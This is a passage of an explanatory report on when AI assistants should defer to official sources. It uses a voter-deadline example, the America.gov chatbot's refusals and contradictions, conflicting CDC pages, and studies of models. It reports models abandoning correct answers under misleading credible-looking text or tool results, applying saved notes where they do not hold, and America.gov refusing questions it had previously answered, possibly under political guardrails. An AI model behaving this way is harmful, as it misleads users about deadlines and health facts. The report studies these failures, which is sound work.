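Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but these tests covered only claims the agent should not have relied on. The same policy would presumably make an agent less willing to use a true correction. A voter who has already told the assistant that the deadline is 15 March would do better to ask it to replace the saved date and to save the region and the election with it.

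A corrected note can also become wrong again, because many agents keep rewriting their notes. *KEEPER* (2026) follows one agent whose notes said it was in a bathroom when it was in a kitchen, and that an empty pot contained an unknown substance. One update corrected the room but kept the error about the pot, although the agent had just observed that the pot was empty. Later the notes gave the wrong room again. The error about the pot remained through several more observations, then disappeared from the notes without being corrected. The researchers selected this episode, so it shows that corrections can be lost but not how often.

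Rules can also deteriorate by becoming too general. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent's notes after 200 rounds of rewriting included advice that could apply to any situation, which did not help the agent choose an action. Similarly, "Consult the electoral commission about deadlines" could turn into "use reliable sources", and the assistant would no longer know where to look.

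Even when a note includes its conditions, an assistant may still apply it where they don't hold. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations, one where a saved preference applied and one where it did not. Seven could tell the two apart in multiple-choice questions. But when writing their own answers, all eight applied the preference to both situations in most pairs, and the rate was still 54–85% with stricter instructions. The test used preferences, not facts, but an assistant could similarly apply a saved deadline to the wrong election.

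### From one voter to the next

Somebody has to decide which corrections should reach other users, whether the operator makes them by changing a shared prompt, document or rule, or the developer makes them by retraining the model. If someone reports that a registration deadline is wrong, the operator can check it against the commission's page before changing anything.

Learning automatically from users' reactions is riskier. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained two very small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, each night on the attempts a judge had accepted during the day. Some of the 127 simulated runs lasted up to a year. Each model served only one simulated user, but a company that trained on many users' reactions would also have to choose which ones to learn from.

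A user's thanks are poor evidence that a date is correct, because a voter who is given the wrong deadline and does not know the right one may still thank the assistant. In a customer service test, simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

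In a shopping test, where users did know the outcome, the share of failures among the training examples strongly predicted how a two-week run ended. The rank correlation was −0.81 across 97 runs, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a worse result. One version of the judge classified polite comments from dissatisfied users as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A more cautious version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 its models did no better than models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes this decline to too few examples, since those the judge selected were still mostly correct.

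### Whether deference to official sources transfers between topics

If a voter or developer teaches a model to rely on the electoral commission for deadlines, the model would ideally also learn to rely on the statistics office for unemployment figures. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a rule to defer to official sources transfers between topics.

Some related evidence suggests that models match sources to subjects, but imperfectly. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, a medical journal's name mattered mainly for medical papers, but general journals such as *PNAS* ranked highly in every field. For papers about computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference. A prestigious official body might likewise influence answers on subjects outside its responsibility.

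Other studies test transfer between sources instead of topics. The fine-tuning by Schuster and colleagues carried over to kinds of source it had not included, but *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found less transfer between users and sources. It identified patterns in the models' activations that made them defer to a source or agree with a user, and removing one pattern mainly affected how the models responded to the cue it came from. A model trained not to defer to users could therefore still defer to a misleading source. This partly conflicts with the results of Shapira and colleagues, in which suppressing sycophancy also made models accept fewer true corrections from experts and reference works. Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights rather than patterns of activation, which may explain some of the difference.

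A direct test could use C3PO's three groups of questions. After teaching a model to defer to the electoral commission on deadlines, researchers would ask about subjects that another official body is responsible for, similar subjects that no official body is responsible for, and unrelated subjects. They would also need to check whether the model chose the right body, since relying on the electoral commission for unemployment figures would apply the correction too broadly. Without such a test, an operator would do better to list each subject with its official source than to expect the model to extend the rule from one example.

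## When the official source is wrong, outdated or imitated

An assistant should defer to the electoral commission on registration deadlines because the commission is nearly always right about them. Deferring to a source makes answers worse if the source is less accurate than the model, if its newest page gives rules that are no longer in force, or if the document only looks official.

### When deference pays

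Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly with probability a, and a source does so with probability b. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. On a yes/no question, they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong:

P(disagree) = (1 − a)b + a(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases in which only the source is right, so

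P(source right | disagree) = (1 − a)b / [(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)]

The table uses a model that is right 85% of the time.

| Source's accuracy | Only the source is right | Only the model is right | They disagree | Source right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% | 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 85% | 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75% | 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% | 25.5% | 50% |
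| 60% | 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% | 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% | 43% | 21% |

Under these assumptions, deferring improves accuracy whenever the source is more accurate than the model on the questions asked. A source with an excellent overall record may still be right only 60% of the time on one politicised topic, and a model that keeps deferring to it will replace many right answers with wrong ones. The 21% in the last row is correct only if the model is still right 85% of the time on that topic. If the dispute has also affected the model's training text and lowered the model's accuracy to 60%, the source is right in half of the disagreements.

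A model's errors are seldom fully independent of an official source's, because models learn partly from what official bodies publish. Suppose the model and the 95% accurate source are both wrong on 4% of questions, instead of the 0.75% expected if their errors were independent. They then disagree on only 12% of questions, and the source is right in 92% of those (11/12). But they also agree on a wrong answer more than five times as often, and comparing them cannot reveal those errors.

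A question about a deadline has more than two possible answers, so the model and the source can disagree even when both are wrong. If their wrong dates always differ, the source is right in 74% of disagreements instead of 77%. More importantly, nobody knows a and b for a particular question. An operator can estimate them from past answers, but a source's past accuracy is a poor guide to its current accuracy if the people in charge of it have recently changed.

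### A government chatbot that contradicted the president

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. According to CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it.

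On its first day, the chatbot contradicted many of President Trump's claims. It said that Americans, not foreign companies, pay the import tariffs, that consumer prices were not falling, and that prosecuted cases of voter fraud were tiny compared with the number of votes cast, according to Cameron's New York Times report, *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*. CNN asked it about Trump's claim to have brought in at least $21 trillion in investment. The chatbot answered that new foreign direct investment was about $232 billion in 2025 and that the White House's own investment page did not document the larger total, according to CNN's report as relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims*. CNN also reported that the chatbot declined some questions and sometimes gave outdated or incomplete evidence.

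The chatbot could contradict the president using only official text because different parts of a government publish different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is responsible for measuring prices, so it, not the president, is the official source on inflation. The chatbot agreed with Trump where an official source supported him, as when it used the name "Gulf of America (formerly the Gulf of Mexico)". Authorities can set a registration deadline or decide what government agencies call a body of water, but they can't decide whether grocery prices have fallen.

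A White House official responded on launch day, telling CNN's Daniel Dale that the site "will continue to be updated" (Raw Story, *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'*, 2026). The chatbot then refused to answer some questions it had previously answered. Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), cover different parts of these events.

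| When | What users observed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | It gave official figures showing that grocery prices had not fallen sharply | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | It refused the question about grocery prices | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | It answered questions of this kind again | Legum |
| 30 September, morning | It refused to tell some users who won the 2020 election, but told others | Lotz |
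| 30 September | It refused a question about fraud in 2020 but still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, later | It told Lotz again that Joe Biden won in 2020 | Lotz |

The chatbot also refused a question about public services. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* describes a user who asked how many people would lose access to Medicaid and other services because of Trump's 2025 budget law. On the first day, the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day, it replied that it did not provide "political commentary" or such estimates.

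Several journalists concluded that the administration had altered the chatbot. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" it, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), though that article's headline states the change as fact. Legum called the change censorship. None of these reports cites an official or document confirming that the administration altered the chatbot.

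Lotz collected other explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that factual questions on charged subjects might be so close to what the model treats as "too political" that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok might also treat the same question differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said guardrails could also be steering the chatbot towards what the president or his party wants.

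The refusals on 30 September seem unlikely to be due to chance alone, because they covered many unrelated subjects in almost the same wording. A new instruction would explain this, but so would a shift of traffic to a model that refuses more readily. The chatbot probably had some rule about politics from the start, since Cameron found it avoiding certain political questions on launch day. The reports may also exaggerate the change, because users had more reason to post answers that had changed than answers that hadn't.

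Asking a fixed list of questions every hour from several places would have helped distinguish random variation in the answers from a change to the system. Only the operators could show who made any change and why, and the GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails.

### Conflicting official pages on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its page on autism and vaccines on 19 November 2025. According to IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026), the old page explained that studies had shown no link. The new page calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. CBS News reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health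 secretary, ordered the change.

Decades of research, including studies of millions of children, have found no link. The revised wording applies a different and very demanding standard of proof, since no number of studies can rule out every possible effect of a vaccine. It cites no discovery that overturns the existing research. The CDC's record on other subjects is a poor guide to how much weight its page on this question should have.

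CBS News asked the America.gov chatbot 37 health questions, starting with vaccines and autism. The CDC's new wording on that subject contradicted the older finding, which was still on other CDC pages. The chatbot pointed out the conflict and quoted both versions. It added that health officials in New York and Colorado considered the new wording inconsistent with the research, and concluded that it could not "verify a single federal conclusion that covers every vaccine".

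This answer is more useful than repeating the revised page, because a parent learns from it that the CDC's pages contradict each other and where to find a reason to doubt the new one. But the parent presumably wanted to know what the research shows, and the chatbot reported what the federal government has concluded. The instruction to use official sources could not determine which page to trust, because both were from the CDC.

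A model that deferred to the revised page would also be relying on a source that most of the public does not follow on this point. In August 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,904 US adults which of two statements was closer to their own view. Fifty-five percent chose the American Academy of Pediatrics' position that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, 18% chose the CDC's revised language, and 27% were unsure. A chatbot's answer seems most likely to influence those who were unsure.

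### A newer page that is no longer in force

CBS News asked the chatbot how it chooses between conflicting pages. It replied that it prefers "the agency that runs the program for a final determination" and after that "the most recent official source". Schuster and colleagues compared models' descriptions of their preferences with their actual preferences and found that the descriptions can be wrong, but this chatbot's answers about hepatitis B were consistent with its description.

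In December 2025 a committee of vaccine advisers whom Kennedy had appointed voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot, and the CDC dropped it. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian E. Murphy, paused the change because he found that the committee probably broke a law requiring balanced advisory panels. The earlier recommendation went back into effect, and the government appealed.

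CBS News asked America.gov about the newborn shot in three different ways. Each time, the chatbot followed the December page and did not mention the court order. The answer was wrong even though the page satisfied both parts of the chatbot's stated rule. The page was genuine, came from the responsible agency and was the newest available.

Deferring to the newest page usually makes sense, because old pages go out of date, as Evrópuvefur's had. It fails when one body's decision suspends what another has published. Similarly, if a court extended voter registration from 15 March to 20 March and the commission had not yet updated its page, an assistant that followed the page would tell people on 17 March that it was too late to register.

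A better rule would be to look for the deadline in force and to check court orders and emergency notices as well as the commission's page. The model would then have to search more than one official site and know which body can overrule which, and that depends on the country and the subject.

### False documents that look authoritative

Counterfeit pages can undo the benefit of deferring to an official source even if the real source never makes a mistake. Suppose genuine commission pages are right 95% of the time and a share f of the pages that appear to come from the commission are counterfeits, all of them wrong. A model that relies on every such page is right with probability 0.95(1 − f). If the model would be right 85% of the time without the pages, relying on them makes it less accurate once f exceeds 1 − 0.85/0.95, or about 10.5%. If it has so little information about local deadlines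 that it would be right only 40% of the time, relying on the pages improves its accuracy until about 58% of them are counterfeit. A model with little knowledge therefore has more to gain from deferring, but is also less able to recognise a fake.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested how well models keep to a right answer when misleading text appears to have a credible source. They collected 2,000 facts that do not change over time, each with about eight related facts. To measure how well a model knew the surroundings of a fact, they calculated

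S = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of attempts in which the model answered the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is 0.36^(1/4), or about 0.77.

The researchers used only main questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, which ordinary tests would count as known. They then added text that either put a wrong name into true statements about the right answer or contained only true statements about a wrong but plausible candidate, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. They attributed the texts to sources at three levels of credibility, with academic papers and famous news outlets at the top, but none of the levels consisted of official bodies.

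The table shows how often four open-weight models still answered correctly after one such text. Before the text, each model was right at least 99% of the time.

| Model | Related facts well known (top 35%) | Related facts poorly known (bottom 35%) | Bottom 35%, reasoning first | Bottom 35%, asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.2% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.4% | 75.2% | 59.3% | 84.1% |
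| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 87.1% | 77.8% | Not tested separately | 84.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 88.2% | 80.3% | 77.0% | 85.1% |

All four models were less likely to keep a correct answer about an isolated fact than about one whose related facts they also had right. In Xu and colleagues' test of source credibility, reported for Qwen3, accuracy fell further at the two higher credibility levels than at the lowest, and the extra drop was larger for isolated facts. Reasoning before answering made the three ordinary models worse. Asking for a second look helped every model except Qwen2.5. The researchers left out facts that change, so they did not test anything like a deadline, but if a model has learned a local deadline at all, it has probably learned it in isolation.

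They also trained Qwen2.5-32B to give the same answer to questions about newly learned facts, whatever text surrounded the question. After this training, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly when the misleading text had a credible source, compared with 41.6% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But the misleading text always supported a wrong answer, so a model could do well on the test by ignoring its context. The researchers warn that such training could also make a model keep false information when it is corrected. The assistant might then keep answering 1 March even after a voter pasted in the commission's page.

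A document can also gain authority from how it reaches the model. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5. In each conversation, the model was asked to choose one of three colour codes for an invented item or abstain. It could not know the right code from training, and in most trials the only record about the item gave a wrong one.

In the first study, the model never gave the wrong code when no message mentioned the item or when the claim appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. When a lookup tool returned the same claim, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials. In a repeat four days later, the model adopted the claim in 7 of 24 trials when it came from the tool, and in none when it came from the assistant's earlier message. The difference between the two kinds of message was therefore repeatable, but its size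 varied.

In a third study, Bronder announced two records at the start, one a tool result and the other ordinary text, told the model to inspect both, and placed them together in the final message. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the text did. This changed the interpretation, because it showed that a claim does not need to arrive through a tool to be persuasive. The model may have accepted the text because the user had introduced both records as material for the task. The same would be true of a counterfeit page if the voter pasted it and asked the assistant to use it.

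Marking the record as unchecked did not reduce false answers. In the first study, the model gave 15 false answers in 24 trials when the tool result included warnings and a field labelled "unchecked", compared with 14 without them. When the record was right, this version reduced correct answers from 11 to 3 out of 12. It added ten fields and reordered the record, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

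Independent checking worked much better. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could verify the code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. However, the tool was always right, and the instructions invited the model to use it. In the voter's case, the equivalent would be the assistant opening the commission's known web address itself instead of trusting a copy. The results come from one researcher, one model and one artificial task, but Opus 5 is a recent model, and it could abstain throughout.

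### Who decides which source to follow

One policy is to designate an official body for each subject and have the model defer to it. This gives predictable answers, and if one is wrong, people know which page to correct and who is responsible for it. The policy works best for facts that the body decides, such as a deadline, where a model has little to add.

The CDC's autism page is a difficult case for this policy because the agency changed its wording without new findings. A defender can reply that public institutions can be corrected, since voters can remove a government and a judge did pause the hepatitis B change. If a model overrules the CDC, it does so because of training that a private company designed, and few outsiders can inspect how the model reached its conclusion. The defender could also limit deference to facts that an agency sets or measures, which would include the unemployment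 rate but not the causes of autism.

Another policy is to weigh the evidence even when an official body disagrees. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, leans toward this policy. It says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts, and it asks Claude to state clear empirical facts plainly even when some people won't welcome them. It also tells Claude to match its trust in an information channel to the channel's security, which is relevant to counterfeit pages and false tool results.

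A model may overrule an official body that is right. Kennedy argues for using AI against expert authority. According to CBS News, he told a summit on the day America.gov launched that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that officials who tell Americans to defer to experts would never dominate them again. A model that overruled experts without good evidence could reject sound medical advice. The models tested by Xu and colleagues gave up correct answers when they received a misleading text, so they are far from reliable at weighing evidence.

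Supporters of weighing evidence can answer that the model doesn't have to rely on its memory, because it can consult research reviews, medical associations and other countries' health agencies. It can also require strong evidence before departing from an official position. Supporters can also point out that deferring to official sources still requires judgement. When two CDC pages conflict, the model has to choose between them, and choosing the newer page was wrong for hepatitis B.

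A third policy is to show the sources and let users choose. America.gov's answer about autism came close to this, and its FAQ page tells users they can review the published sources themselves. This respects people's ability to judge and lets them notice an old date or an unfamiliar web address. But it can make a well-supported finding and a poorly supported claim look equally credible. It also gives little help to a voter who needs one date by the end of the day.

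Its supporters can reply that showing several sources does not require giving them equal weight. For example, the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ask models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to give attention in proportion to that support. An answer about autism could begin with what decades of studies have found, then quote the revised CDC page with its date and explain why researchers dispute it. An answer to the voter could give 15 March in the first line and a link to the commission's page in the second.

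Neither company's text makes official status decisive, but neither specifies who decides which sources are reliable. Leaving the choice to the model is not neutral either, since most models favour government sources even without instructions. On America.gov, the same administration oversees the agencies whose pages the chatbot cites and controls the chatbot's instructions, which, as Lotz notes, the public cannot see. The government would not control a private developer's list of reliable sources, but users could inspect it only if the developer published it.

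Publishing the list of sources, the rules for resolving conflicts and a dated record of changes would help under any of the three policies. It would not settle who should write the rules, but it would have shown on 30 September whether America.gov's instructions had changed. The question will matter more once the site does more than answer questions. A version planned for early 2027 will let people complete forms and applications, such as enrolling in Medicare, so an outdated page could then lead to a wrong application as well as a wrong answer.
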